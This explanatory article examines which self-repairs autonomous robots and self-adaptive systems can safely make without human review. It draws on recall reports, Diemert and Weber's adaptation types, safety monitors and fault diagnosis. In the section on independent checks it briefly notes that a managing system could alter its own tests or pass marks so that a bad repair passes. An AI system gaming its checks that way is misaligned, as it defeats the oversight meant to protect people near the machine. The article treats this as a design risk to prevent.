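# Which repairs an autonomous system can safely apply to itself

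## What self-repair is and how far it can go

Self-repair is a lasting change that a machine or program makes to itself so that a known fault does not recur. The change may be to its data, settings, code, structure or learned weights, which are the numbers that training sets inside a neural network. Self-repair belongs to the study of self-adaptive systems, which *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) describes as systems that adjust their behaviour while running to suit variable or changing conditions. Many autonomous machines do not adapt in this way. For example, a parcel robot with one fixed configuration can find its own way down a street but never changes how it drives.

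Engineers want self-repair because they cannot foresee everything a robot will meet. "There are millions of things that can go wrong and will go wrong," said Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. But every repair changes a machine that moves among people, so a wrong one can hurt them.

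### A chain across a car park

Suppose a small wheeled delivery robot turns into a car park one evening. Its camera does not detect a thin chain hung across the entrance, and the robot drives into it.

Three parts of the robot's software were involved in the collision. The perception module, usually a neural network, turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as a kerb on the left, a pedestrian ahead and open ground beyond. The path planner uses that description and a map to choose a route. The controller turns the route into steering, braking and wheel speed. The path planner and the controller both worked correctly, but the perception module had described the entrance as open ground, so the planner chose a path through it, which the controller followed.

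Waymo runs driverless taxis in the United States. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, the company listed 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024. Nobody was hurt. Waymo attributed the collisions to how its software detected the barriers or how it responded to them, so it is unclear how many were failures of perception. The recall covered 1,212 vehicles, and the remedy was new software.

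In March 2026, two delivery robots from different companies smashed through the glass of Chicago bus shelters within 48 hours of each other, according to Popular Science's *Delivery robots keep crashing into bus shelters*. Their sensors may have missed the glass, since clean glass is notoriously hard to detect, but neither company had explained its crash.

### The range of repairs

A system can work around a fault in one component by changing another. The perception module missed the chain, but the quickest remedy is to mark the entrance on the map and leave the module unchanged. The table lists the main choices, from narrowest to widest.

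| Repair | What it changes | Where it runs | What it does about the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a hazard region | Map data: an area that the path planner avoids or treats as costly | On the robot; the operator's data centre can pass the region to other robots | Keeps robots away from this entrance; chains elsewhere remain undetected |
| Switch to a prepared configuration | Settings, chosen from a set that engineers built earlier | On the robot | A slower profile for car parks softens the impact; a profile that leans on a second sensor may catch the chain |
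| Change the controller | The rule, or the numbers in it, that turns a path into steering and braking | On the robot for small adjustments, in the data centre for a new design | Very little: a controller cannot brake for an obstacle that is missing from the description |
| Retrain the perception module | Learned weights | Usually in the data centre, which then sends the new version to the robot | May reveal thin chains everywhere, and may make the robot worse at detecting something else |
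| Redesign the system | Code and structure, for instance a new module or a different way of combining sensors | In the data centre | Could remove the cause, but replaces parts of the system that people had tested |

A technician can look at a hazard region on a map and see what effect it will have. New weights affect what the robot detects on every street it uses, and nobody can tell by reading them which objects the robot will now miss.

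Companies often make more than one repair for a single fault. In May 2024, a Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) that several things had to go wrong together for such a collision to happen, including the perception system giving the pole a low damage score and the map lacking a hard road edge between the pole and the driveable surface. Waymo changed both the software and the map, and finished updating all 672 vehicles about two weeks after the crash.

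A narrow repair can reduce the risk while a lasting one is developed. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected flood water that it could not safely cross, slowed down and carried on. That same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. More than two weeks later it was still developing the final remedy. Starship Technologies in effect created a hazard region in Tallinn in October 2026, after one of its delivery robots entered a crossing on a red light. Up to nine bus passengers were injured when their driver braked, according to ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*. Starship blamed darkness, a lit billboard behind the traffic lights, and pedestrian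 and vehicle signals that lined up from the robot's position, according to El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*. The company routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*.

A narrow repair can also fail to prevent another form of the same fault. In April 2026 Waymo reviewed six events in which its cars had driven past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways. It restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and this time changed the software. It reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that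 the software had sometimes failed to recognise the zone and sometimes given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

In all these cases the company made the repair. A vehicle that repaired itself would have to do the same work alone, including judging how far the fault extends beyond where it first appeared, the step that went wrong in April.

### What counts as a repair

When the robot's bumper touches the chain, the robot stops. This momentary reaction limits the damage but leaves the robot unchanged, so it will hit the chain again the next evening.

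Fault tolerance means continuing to work despite a fault. If a robot's camera fails and the robot finishes its delivery using a laser scanner, the design has tolerated the failure, but the camera is still broken. Engineers have become very good at fault tolerance. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) credits decades of such work for the reliability of IBM's zSeries servers, which had a mean time to failure of several decades.

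A repair is a change that outlasts the incident that prompted it. The boundary between tolerating a fault and repairing it is not always sharp, but a robot that switches to its laser scanner for ten minutes has tolerated a fault, while one that stores the switch as its new default for car parks has made a repair. The difference matters for safety because, unlike a bad temporary reaction, a bad repair stays in place after the incident and may spread to every robot that receives it.

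### The loop that makes the change

To repair itself, a robot needs one part that drives and another that monitors the driving and changes it. Diemert and Weber call these the managed system and the managing system, following the computer scientist Weyns. The managed system must give the managing system a means of changing it. For example, a function that locates the robot on the pavement might accept a network request to switch to another configuration. Because such requests travel over a network, the managing system need not be on the robot.

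The common design for a managing system is a loop of four steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) around a shared store of knowledge, abbreviated to MAPE-K. In the car park, the monitor would record a jolt from the bumper at a spot where the perception module had reported open ground, and save both facts in the store. The analyser would check the record against the designers' goals, find that the robot had failed to avoid an obstacle, and draw up candidate changes, such as a hazard region across the entrance or a slower profile for car parks. The planning step, which is separate from the path planner, would pick one candidate and work out how to get from the present configuration to the new one. The executor would then make the change, and the store would keep the updated picture of the system for the next loop.

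The planning step has two jobs because a repair can do harm through the new configuration or through the sequence of steps that installs it. Diemert and Weber call these the adaptation option and the adaptation action, and they consider an adaptation safe only if every option and every action is safe. For example, a robot that stops halfway across a road to load a corrected map is in danger while the map loads, even if the map is flawless.

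### Early software that recovered from its own failures

In May 1999 the spacecraft Deep Space 1 ran autonomously for a week. According to *Automatic Recovery from Software Failure*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, engineers introduced faults during that week, and the onboard software detected and diagnosed them, then worked around them by reconfiguring the spacecraft's spare hardware.

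IBM brought a similar ambition to data centres. In 2001 it warned that computing systems were becoming too complex for people to manage, and two years later Kephart and Chess, both at IBM, set out the monitor-analyse-plan-execute loop as the core of what they called autonomic computing. Their example of self-healing is an accounting system that installs five new software modules. Within minutes, automatic tests find faulty output from three of them, and the system reverts to its old version. A diagnostic program then reads the log files, identifies the module responsible and sends a report to a human developer, who fixes it. Kephart and Chess also imagined systems that would install a known patch themselves and alert a programmer if no patch existed.

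*Automatic Recovery from Software Failure* extended the spacecraft method to software. The method, called model-based recovery, detects a failure, diagnoses which component failed, and looks for another way to achieve the intended result. Engineers first write a model of each component that lists the modes it can be in (such as working or failed), the behaviour to expect in each mode, and how likely the component is to move from one mode to another. While the system runs, a reasoning program searches for the combination of modes that best explains the sensor readings. It then rules out any procedure that depends on a component it diagnoses as beyond repair, and looks for an alternative that still reaches the goal.

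The researchers tried this with two rovers searching simulated Martian terrain for scientific targets. They placed a large rock to block the first rover's view. The rover's cameras detected the rock, and the software replanned so that the second rover would look from another side. There the second rover's vision algorithm failed in the rock's deep shadow, so the software switched to one that worked in low light, and the rovers finished the mission. The demonstration covered a single scenario and did not measure how often the method fails. The method also requires developers to supply more than one way of doing each task and to keep the models consistent with the software, because a wrong model can lead the system to miss a fault or attribute it to a healthy component.

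A more recent robot tests its own parts to find a fault. In *Self-Debugging Robots*, Thierauf and Scheutz covered the head camera of a Fetch robot, a wheeled machine with one arm, so that the robot perceived obstacles wherever it turned. The robot tried to look at its own gripper and could not see it, so either the camera or the arm had failed. It then moved the arm in front of its laser scanner and found that the arm worked. It concluded that something was blocking the camera and swept the arm past the lens to clear it. Nobody had scripted that sequence of tests, although an expert had described in advance how the robot's parts depend on one another.

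All of these systems could work from a mismatch between what they expected and what they observed. The spacecraft's hardware stopped behaving as its model predicted, and the Fetch robot could not detect a gripper that it had recorded as present. With the chain, no mismatch appears until impact, because the description, the planned path and the robot's motion all agree even though they are wrong. The older systems also used remedies that already existed, such as spare hardware, a second algorithm, the previous version or actions the robot could already perform. Retraining produces weights that did not exist before the fault, and software that rewrites its own code departs even further from existing remedies.

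### What makes a repair safe or unsafe

In safety engineering, a hazard is a system state or set of conditions that will lead to an accident if the surroundings are at their worst. Diemert and Weber take this definition from the safety researcher Leveson. By this definition, the hazard is a robot moving towards an obstacle that is missing from its description of the surroundings, not the chain it met tonight. Tomorrow the obstacle could be a cable at the height of a cyclist's wheel. A "hazard region", where the word has its everyday sense of a place to avoid, removes one occasion for the accident at the car park, but the robot could still move towards a missing obstacle elsewhere.

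The operational domain is the set of places and conditions in which a system is meant to operate. For a parcel robot, it might be fair-weather days on chosen streets in one city centre, where the pavements look much alike. The domain can change without warning. Diemert and Weber imagine a city that paints some pavement edges bright red to mark no-stopping zones, and the robot can then no longer find the edge. An operator can also shrink the domain on purpose, as Waymo did after the flood.

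A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. Engineers often draw it as a tree, with a broad claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom. They have traditionally finished it before the system goes into service, so a later self-repair can make some of the evidence out of date. Suppose one claim is that the robot detects obstacles across its path, and the evidence is a set of tests on version 12 of the perception module. If the robot retrains the module to version 13, those tests no longer cover the software it is running. If it instead marks a hazard region and goes around it, the tests still apply, but someone has to show that the detour is safe.

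### Two meanings of "without human review"

The phrase can mean that no person approves the particular change, or that no person has approved even the kind of change. Diemert and Weber found the same ambiguity in the word "adaptation", which other researchers had used both for a single change and for a general description of the changes a system can make. They chose the general description, which they call an adaptation model and which specifies the parameters that may change and their limits.

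People can approve a type of repair before any fault occurs. For example, an operator might rule that a robot may add a hazard region up to ten metres across at the site of a collision, may never delete one, and must report each addition. If the robot then closes off the car-park entrance at nine in the evening, it acts without human review in the sense used here, because no person approved that individual change before it took effect, even though people reviewed the rule months earlier. A definition that also required nobody to have reviewed the rule would be less useful, because hardly anyone proposes to field a robot whose possible changes nobody has considered at all.

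Kephart and Chess expected automated functions to gain authority gradually. The functions would at first only gather information, later advise, and eventually make the lower-level decisions while people made fewer and broader ones. The delay before anyone can respond to a problem is a better argument for automatic repair than fleet size. It can last minutes or hours, and a second robot may already be heading for the chain in that time. Fleet size is still some reason to automate, since Starship has several thousand robots and cannot watch them all constantly, as its head of operations said in ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*. But approving an occasional map change is far less work than watching every robot drive, and Waymo restricted its whole fleet on the day of the flood.

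Approving a class of changes in advance is harder than examining and approving a single change, because the approver has to be satisfied with every change the class allows, including ones nobody has yet imagined. The limits are fairly easy to write down for hazard regions, but nobody can list the acceptable values for learned weights. Diemert and Weber therefore sort adaptations into four types according to how much designers can show before the system goes into service.

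## Deciding in advance which repairs may be automatic

Diemert and Weber base their four types on the rule that both the adaptation option (the new configuration) and the adaptation action (the steps that install it) must be safe, meaning that neither may cause or contribute to a hazard. Both requirements apply to the managed system, because a managing system can only hurt someone through the machine it changes. Designers must classify every adaptation the managing system can make, including ones that seem harmless, such as a delivery robot's voice interface adjusting to a local accent.

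### The four types, worked through on a water heater

The example is a heater that receives water at a varying temperature and flow rate and warms it to a temperature that an operator sets. The controller calculates the heating power from the gap between the actual and set temperatures, the sum of past gaps, and how fast the gap is changing. It multiplies each of these by a number called a gain. With large gains, the water heats quickly but can overshoot the set temperature. A managing system adjusts the gains so that the water reaches the new temperature in under 60 seconds when the operator raises the setting. The hazard is water leaving the heater at more than 90 °C for longer than 2 seconds.

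A Type 0 adaptation does not affect safety-critical functions. Designers must argue this in the safety case, which stays fixed once the system is in service. Without further protection, changing the heater's gains does affect safety. Designers can make the change Type 0 by adding a separate safety monitor that measures the temperature of the outgoing water and, if it passes 90 °C, closes a valve and cuts the power within 2 seconds. They must then show that no change of gains can impair the monitor, and that the monitor measures and responds reliably.

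A Type I adaptation does affect safety-critical functions, but designers define every option in advance and show in the safety case that each is safe throughout the operational domain. The heater might have ten sets of gains, each of which has passed analysis and simulation. Designers must also show that the managing system applies only those ten sets and that switching between them is safe. The safety case again stays fixed. Even an infinite range of gains would qualify if designers could show that all of it was safe. The managing system may use machine learning to choose among the options, since a poor choice would only make the heater slow.

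In a Type II adaptation, the options are still fixed in advance, but each is safe only under stated conditions. The heater starts on option 1, a cautious setting that is safe for a wide range of inflows. Option 9 has large gains and suits fast-flowing water below 2 °C, which a northern town might have. The managing system records the inflow for an extended period and switches to option 9 only if the statistics show with high confidence that the water is consistently that cold and fast. It also writes the new limits and the supporting data into a dynamic safety case, which the system updates while in service.

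The designers' fixed obligations resemble those of Type I, except that the designers need only show that each option is safe under its own conditions. The dynamic part of the case must show that those conditions hold now and that the system will cope if they stop holding. Diemert and Weber are inconsistent about the second requirement. In their text, they accept a breach of the conditions if it is improbable enough, but in their summary table they require the system either to handle breaches safely or to make them impossible.

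The 2022 scheme also required each Type II adaptation to tighten the limits on the operational domain. Read strictly, that rule would stop the heater from going back to option 1 when the water warmed in spring, even though option 1 is the more cautious setting. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, dropped the requirement. A system may now return to an earlier configuration if the conditions for that configuration hold. Adaptations that only tighten the limits are now a special case called Type IIb. The newer rule is more practical, but it makes every switch depend on up-to-date readings.

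Type III covers options that designers cannot list, or cannot show to be safe, before the system goes into service. Suppose a neural network controls the heater, and the managing system can change the network's weights and the number and size of its layers. Each candidate network must first pass a suite of simulations that probe for dangerous behaviour. The managing system then installs it, adds the simulation results to the safety case and restarts the safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in service to check whether the safety case still holds.

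Before the system goes into service, designers of a Type III adaptation must show that:

- the managing system installs changes safely;
- the adaptation is reasonably safe on the evidence available so far, for example from simulations of how the system might adapt;
- the procedure for assessing candidates is suitable, even if it has limitations;
- the managing system will not apply a candidate that it has found unsafe;
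- it will detect changes in the indicators and respond to them.

Once in service, the system must keep adding evidence from its assessments and the indicators to the safety case. Even then, some doubt remains about every change because automated assessment has limits. Diemert and Weber include that doubt in the definition of the type.

Researchers are still working out how to update safety cases automatically. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) credits the idea of dynamic safety cases to Denney and colleagues, and uses monitors on safety performance indicators to revise confidence in the safety argument. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) aims to combine proofs made before deployment, monitoring in service and later updates in one process. An earlier method, ENTRUST, has run on an underwater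 vehicle and a stock-trading platform, but Diemert and Weber point out that those trials seem to have dealt mainly with reliability and performance rather than safety.

The types rank how uncertain designers are about safety, not how bad an accident would be. A Type III change to a toy may matter less than a Type I change to a lorry's brakes, so Diemert and Weber suggest that regulators use the types alongside existing risk levels. By 2022 they had tried the scheme only on the water heater, and they acknowledged that the scheme might lack a type or impose duties too heavy to be practical.

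### What can go wrong in the managing system

All four types assume that the managing system does what its designers intended. Most earlier hazard analysis methods for self-adaptive systems made the same assumption and covered only faults in the managed system. Diemert and Weber's 2023 paper applies Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis to the managing system as well. This method treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers and the things they control. For each command, they ask what would happen if a controller gave it wrongly, failed to give it, gave it at the wrong moment or stopped it too soon. They then write scenarios that could lead to each dangerous case.

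Even a Type 0 adaptation can cause harm in this way. The managing system might request measurements so often that the main controller runs short of processor time. With Type I, a defect might make the managing system apply a configuration outside the approved set, or corrupted memory might alter the set. Type II adds the danger of late or missing information. If the heater's record of the inflow is out of date, the managing system may select option 9 after the water has warmed. With Type III, the command to return to a safe configuration may come late or never, and the adaptation goals may be outdated or conflict with one another.

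With this method, Diemert and Weber found 8 potentially unsafe commands in the heater, 29 in a wireless sensor network and 45 in an underwater vehicle. In one scenario, a sensor on the underwater vehicle slows down. The managing system receives correct information about this, but its model of how speed affects accuracy is wrong, so it raises the vehicle's speed and the sensors record bad data. In a scenario for the sensor network, conflicting goals leave the managing system unable to choose a plan, so it makes no repair and an alarm never reaches the security staff. Diemert and Weber wrote only one or two scenarios for each command and did not test whether other analysts would find the same ones, so the counts don't show how complete the analysis is.

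### How a safety monitor changes the type

With an independent monitor, designers only have to prove that the monitor works and that no repair can affect it, instead of proving every possible repair safe. For a neural network this is far easier, which makes the monitor the most promising route to automatic retraining. But the monitor only covers hazards it can detect and stop, so a temperature monitor on the heater does not protect against a leak.

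For a monitor to be independent, its code and settings must be out of the managing system's reach, and the two parts must not fail together. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists ways a monitor can fail along with the system it oversees, through sharing sensors, internal states, clocks or control authority. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, allow a monitor to take the same inputs as the components it watches if it is otherwise independent of them. They also warn that duplicating a component gives no protection if both copies have the same weakness.

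In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) work out which outputs of a machine-learning system a monitor may safely use. They draw the software as a graph whose arrows show which functions depend on others, and so how faults can spread. Suppose a preprocessing stage feeds the main obstacle detector, and both are faulty. The monitor can still catch an obstacle the detector misses, unless it also uses the preprocessing output, in which case the preprocessing fault may disable it too. The chance of the fault getting past both detector and monitor is then f₁ × f₃, where f₁ is the probability that a detector fault reaches the planner and f₃ is the probability that a preprocessing fault reaches the monitor. If both probabilities were one half, a quarter of such faults would get through. Bansal and colleagues therefore forbid a monitor to use anything upstream of the function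 it guards.

They do allow it to use lane detection, because in their graph neither lane detection nor obstacle detection depends on the other. This is sound as long as the system doesn't change. But in their simulated car, one neural network produces both outputs, so retraining it to detect chains could also change where it places the lanes, even though lane detection was independent of the original fault.

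A repair can also make a monitor unreliable without touching it, by changing the vehicle that the monitor was set up for. In *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2025) built a monitor for parcel-delivery vehicles that uses the vehicle's speed and steering to calculate a zone ahead of it. The monitor triggers an emergency stop if a lidar, or laser scanner, detects enough points inside the zone. When they moved the monitor from a one-eighth-scale model to a full-size vehicle, they had to collect new data on how the vehicle moved, adjust the zone and filter out false lidar points. A repair that installs a new controller could require similar changes, because the old zone could be too short if the new controller brakes more gently.

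The monitor also needs enough time to act. Aniculaesei and colleagues report that in track tests at 5 to 20 metres per second, the monitor requested an emergency stop 1 metre before impact. If braking began at that distance, it was too late even at the lowest speed, because a vehicle braking hard, at 8 m/s², needs about 1.6 metres to stop from 5 metres per second. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers give every monitored condition a threshold, a response and a deadline for that response.

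A proof that a monitor will act may not show that it will act in time. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) wrote a small program that stops a wheeled inspection robot when an obstacle comes within 5 centimetres. They checked by computer that, in every possible run, once the program registers that the robot is too close, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped. Their tool could not express a time limit. The robot stopped every time in laboratory tests, but the heater's monitor must act within 2 seconds, so a proof that it eventually acts would not meet its safety case. The robot's stopping program also shared a lidar and a computer with the navigation software, which Benjumea and colleagues accepted only for a proof of concept.

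The monitor would have to detect the chain, which is thin. The lidar monitor that Bansal and colleagues use is guaranteed to detect an obstacle only if its height is at least kx + b, where x is its distance and k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm, so a more distant obstacle must be taller. A chain a centimetre thick would probably fail this condition at any distance that left room to brake. Diemert and Weber themselves present the heater as a stand-in for systems where an independent monitor is not feasible or is itself subject to adaptation. Their example is the parcel-delivery robot.

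### A provisional classification of the robot's repairs

The table applies the scheme to the robot that hit the chain. Diemert and Weber did not classify these repairs. The types are based on the assumption that the robot has no independent monitor that can detect the chain.

| Repair | Provisional type | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Add a hazard region | II | Rules can fix the permitted size and place in advance, but the region is safe only if the robot has a safe way round or a safe place to wait |
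| Switch to a prepared configuration | I or II | Type I if the profile is safe everywhere; Type II if, for example, a slow car-park profile would leave the robot on a crossing when the lights change |
| Change the controller | I or II for settings within a range that engineers have proved safe; III for a newly computed rule | Whether the proof covers every setting the robot could choose |
| Retrain the perception module | III | Nobody can list the possible weights or test them all in advance |
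| Redesign the system | III, if the scheme fits at all | A new structure may also invalidate the procedure for assessing it |

Hazard regions and prepared configurations resemble what Hawkins and colleagues call a reduced operating domain, a narrower set of conditions that engineers specify in advance for use after a failure. In their example, a passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors may travel only at low speed. A robot can also select such a mode itself. In AC-ROS, a system that Diemert and Weber review, a small four-wheeled research vehicle checks its safety case as it drives and picks a response from a fixed list if part of the case no longer holds.

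Redesign is at the other extreme. Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to repeat their failure analysis whenever they change a design to remove a failure, in case the change has introduced new ones. Their guidance covers development, but a robot that redesigned itself in service would have to repeat the analysis too. Diemert and Weber describe their hazard analysis method as one for engineers at design time, and nobody has yet used it on a running system.

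### Further criteria

The types depend on what designers can show in advance. An engineer might also want simpler rules for deciding whether a particular repair can go ahead without human review, and five are worth testing.

#### The repair only restricts behaviour

Forbidding a robot to do something does not always make it safer. The test robot in *Safe-ROS* could stop beside a hazard, and Benjumea and colleagues caution that stopping does not guarantee a safe state. Marking a hazard region across a pavement might send a delivery robot into the road. Restrictions that are harmless individually can also be dangerous in combination if the last one closes the only remaining safe route.

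Bansal and colleagues state an assumption for their monitor that can serve as a better rule. There must be a set of states in which the vehicle always has at least one safe action, and taking that action must keep the vehicle within the set. A restriction is therefore acceptable if it never removes the last safe action. For the delivery robot, that means checking that every new hazard region leaves it a safe route or place to wait, even if the robot is already inside the region when the restriction takes effect.

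Lifting a restriction needs more caution than imposing one. The vehicle that Aniculaesei and colleagues tested could make an emergency stop by itself, but a remote operator had to confirm that the path was clear before the vehicle returned to full autonomy. The same division would suit hazard regions, which a robot could add by itself but remove only with a person's approval.

#### The effects are bounded

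The limit has to apply to something that matters for safety. Capping changes to the heater's gains limits the water temperature only if someone has worked out how the temperature depends on the gains. The same problem is much worse in a neural network. Bansal and colleagues note that changing a single pixel can drastically alter a network's output, and there is no reason to expect small changes in its weights to be more predictable. A region ten metres across is easier to judge because it mainly affects routes, which a program can list. The number of machines also matters, since a region that blocks the wrong path does less damage if it is sent to one robot than to the whole fleet.

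#### The repair can be undone

Undoing a repair restores the earlier configuration, along with the fault that prompted the repair, but it does not undo any injury the repair caused. The earlier configuration may also have become unsafe since the repair, so Diemert and Weber let a Type II system return to an earlier configuration only if that configuration's conditions hold.

The bigger weakness is that someone or something must detect a bad repair before it can be undone. In the Type III heater, the managing system resets the controller if the water has spent more than 60 seconds of the last hour within 5% of the 90 °C limit. Water that rose quickly from 80 °C to 95 °C and stayed there for 3 seconds would meet the definition of a hazard without triggering the reset. Being able to undo a repair therefore limits how long the harm lasts, but prevents it only if the warning sign reliably comes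 before the hazard.

#### Something that the repair did not alter can check it

If a robot retrains its perception module and then uses that module to confirm that the road ahead is clear, the check will miss any obstacle that the retrained module can't see. The bumper, a separate lidar program or a set of recorded drives labelled by people would provide an independent check. For the heater, the thermometer provides one, because its readings don't depend on the network's weights.

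This criterion is the most useful of the five for learned components because applying it does not require anybody to understand the new weights. Designers must prevent the managing system from changing the tests, the pass mark or the recorded data, because it could otherwise alter the test to pass a bad repair. The check can also assess only the situations it covers, so recorded drives that contain no thin chains cannot show whether the robot now detects them.

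#### The diagnosis is sound

*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) points out that faults early in a perception system spread through its later stages, so the part that gives wrong output may not be the part that is broken. How much a wrong diagnosis matters depends on the type of repair. With Type I, every option is safe everywhere, so a mistaken choice leaves the fault in place but adds no new danger. With Type II, the managing system must at least identify its operating conditions correctly. With Type III, a wrong diagnosis can cause both the repair and its test to address the wrong problem. For example, a robot that wrongly attributes the missed chain to darkness may train on night-time images, pass a night-time test and still hit a chain in daylight.

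If the diagnosis is wrong, even a harmless repair may lead people to believe the fault has gone. Waymo's cars entered closed construction lanes in May 2026, after the company had dealt with what looked like the same problem in April. A robot should therefore keep any temporary restriction in place until the outside check shows that the lasting repair works.

### The cost of waiting for review

The old fault stays in place during a review, but applying a repair without review risks adding a new fault that a reviewer would have caught. The two harms can be roughly compared. Waiting for review causes F × T of harm, where F is the harm per hour from the old fault and T is the length of the review in hours. Skipping review causes an expected harm of p × c × B × D, where p is the chance that the repair is bad, c is the share of bad repairs that a reviewer would have caught, B is the extra harm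 per hour from a bad repair, and D is the number of hours before someone undoes it.

The numbers below are assumptions chosen to show how the comparison works. A robot hitting a chain counts as one unit of harm, and an injured person counts as 50. In the first case, one robot an hour reaches the car park and hits the chain. A bad hazard region would send that robot on a detour that injures somebody on one trip in 50. In the second case, the car park already has a good hazard region, but the fleet still hits a chain somewhere else once every 50 hours. A badly retrained module would injure one person every 10 hours across the fleet.

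| | Hazard region | Retrained perception module |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per hour from the old fault (F) | 1 | 0.02 |
| Hours of review (T) | 2 | 48 |
| **Cost of waiting** | **2** | **0.96** |
| Chance that the repair is bad (p) | 5% | 5% |
| Share of bad repairs a reviewer would catch (c) | 80% | 80% |
| Extra harm per hour from a bad repair (B) | 1 | 5 |
| Hours before someone undoes it (D) | 8 | 24 |
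| **Cost of skipping review** | **0.32** | **4.8** |

Given these figures, the robot should add the hazard region at once but wait for review before using the retrained module. Adding the region at once would remain the better choice until almost a third of such regions were bad. Using the retrained module without review would be better only if fewer than 1% of new versions were bad, and showing that would take a lot of testing.

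Faster detection could reverse the second result. If the operator could find and undo a bad module within an hour instead of a day, the cost of skipping review would fall from 4.8 to 0.2. A person watching the robots may not be quick enough. Hawkins and colleagues warn that people who monitor autonomous systems often miss the moment to step in, and that a driver taking over an autonomous car can need around 35 seconds to steer steadily.

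The result also depends on the hazard region already being in place. Without it, robots would keep hitting the chain in the car park throughout the 48-hour review, and waiting would lead to a loss of about 49 units, ten times the loss from installing the new module unreviewed. An operator whose robots can make the narrow repair by themselves therefore has much less reason to rush the wide one.

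## Finding the fault and choosing what to change

The cost comparison assumed that somebody already knew what had gone wrong. A robot that has just hit a chain has only a jolt from the bumper and a log of the last few seconds. To find a repair, it must detect that something is wrong, isolate the part responsible, and then test whether changing that part would have prevented the failure.

### One collision, four explanations

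At least four faults could have sent the robot into the chain, and each calls for a different response.

| Explanation | Evidence that would point to it | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | The recorded image shows the chain clearly, but the perception module reported open ground | Add a hazard region now, retrain the module later |
| Stale map | The module reported a faint obstacle, and the software discarded it because the map showed an open entrance | Correct the map, and perhaps the weight that the software gives it |
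| Late brake | The chain was in the description before impact, but the robot braked too late or too gently | Adjust the controller, or switch to a slower profile |
| Dirty lens | The same blurred patch appears in the same part of every image | Clean the lens and leave the software alone |

If the log shows that the chain was in the description two seconds before impact, the perception module worked and the braking needs attention. A dirty lens and a missed detection are harder to tell apart, because in both cases the description shows only open ground.

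*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) warns that the first part to behave oddly may not be the cause of a failure, because its behaviour may be a knock-on effect of another fault, an attempt to compensate for one, or a coincidence. Its method looks for the module whose behaviour best explains the failure. The search also has to cover several modules at once. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) cites a study of 221 bugs in robot software, in which failures often involved several communicating components even when the fix was confined to one file.

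A diagnostic program can only choose from the causes its designers listed. *CorrectAD* (2025) uses an AI model to examine six camera views of a simulated collision and classify its cause as the foreground, the background or the weather. A program limited to those three options could not identify an outdated map or late braking as the cause.

### Comparing sensors

A robot with several sensors can look for faults by checking whether they agree. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) applies this idea to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Apollo detects obstacles separately by lidar, camera and radar, then fuses the results. The researchers compared every pair of these four outputs, including the fused one, in three ways, making 18 tests. The tests check whether the two outputs contain the same number of obstacles in the area that both cover, place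 the same obstacle no more than 2.5 metres apart, and classify it the same way.

If a test comparing two outputs fails, at least one of them is wrong, unless the failure is a false alarm, but the test doesn't show which. Several tests together can narrow down the source of the fault. For example, if the camera disagrees with both the lidar and the fused result, the simplest explanation is a camera fault, although the lidar and the fusion could both be wrong.

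The number of simultaneous faults the tests can identify depends on how reliable the tests are. If a test always fails when either output is wrong, Apollo's 18 tests can correctly identify any combination of up to five faults. If a test may pass when both outputs are wrong, the guarantee drops to three. If it may pass even when only one is wrong, there is no guarantee.

Antonante and colleagues tried several ways of combining the tests in simulated scenes, including an overturned lorry and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked one. Their best method overall, which weighs the probabilities of different faults, gave the right answer about 93% of the time and took less than a millisecond. About 85% of the faults it reported were real, but it found only 67% of the faults that occurred. The accuracy figure is higher because most possible faults were absent most of the time.

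This approach can fail when the obstacle is a thin chain. If both the camera and the lidar miss it, they report the same number of obstacles and the test passes.

### Silent failures

When that happens, nothing in the software looks broken. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) uses the term "silent failure" for cases where a system carries on confidently with a wrong or incomplete picture of the world. No program crashes, no sensor disconnects, and the path planner and controller work normally, as they did in the car park.

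In an example from Or, who runs the company STATE16, a warehouse robot moves at 1.2 metres per second. It travels 0.30 metres before it reacts and another 0.45 metres while braking. With a safety margin of 0.20 metres, it needs 0.95 metres of clear space. If a pallet blocks its view so that it can rely on only 0.8 metres, it should slow down or stop. But if it takes its clearance from an old map that shows an empty aisle, the movement will pass the same check.

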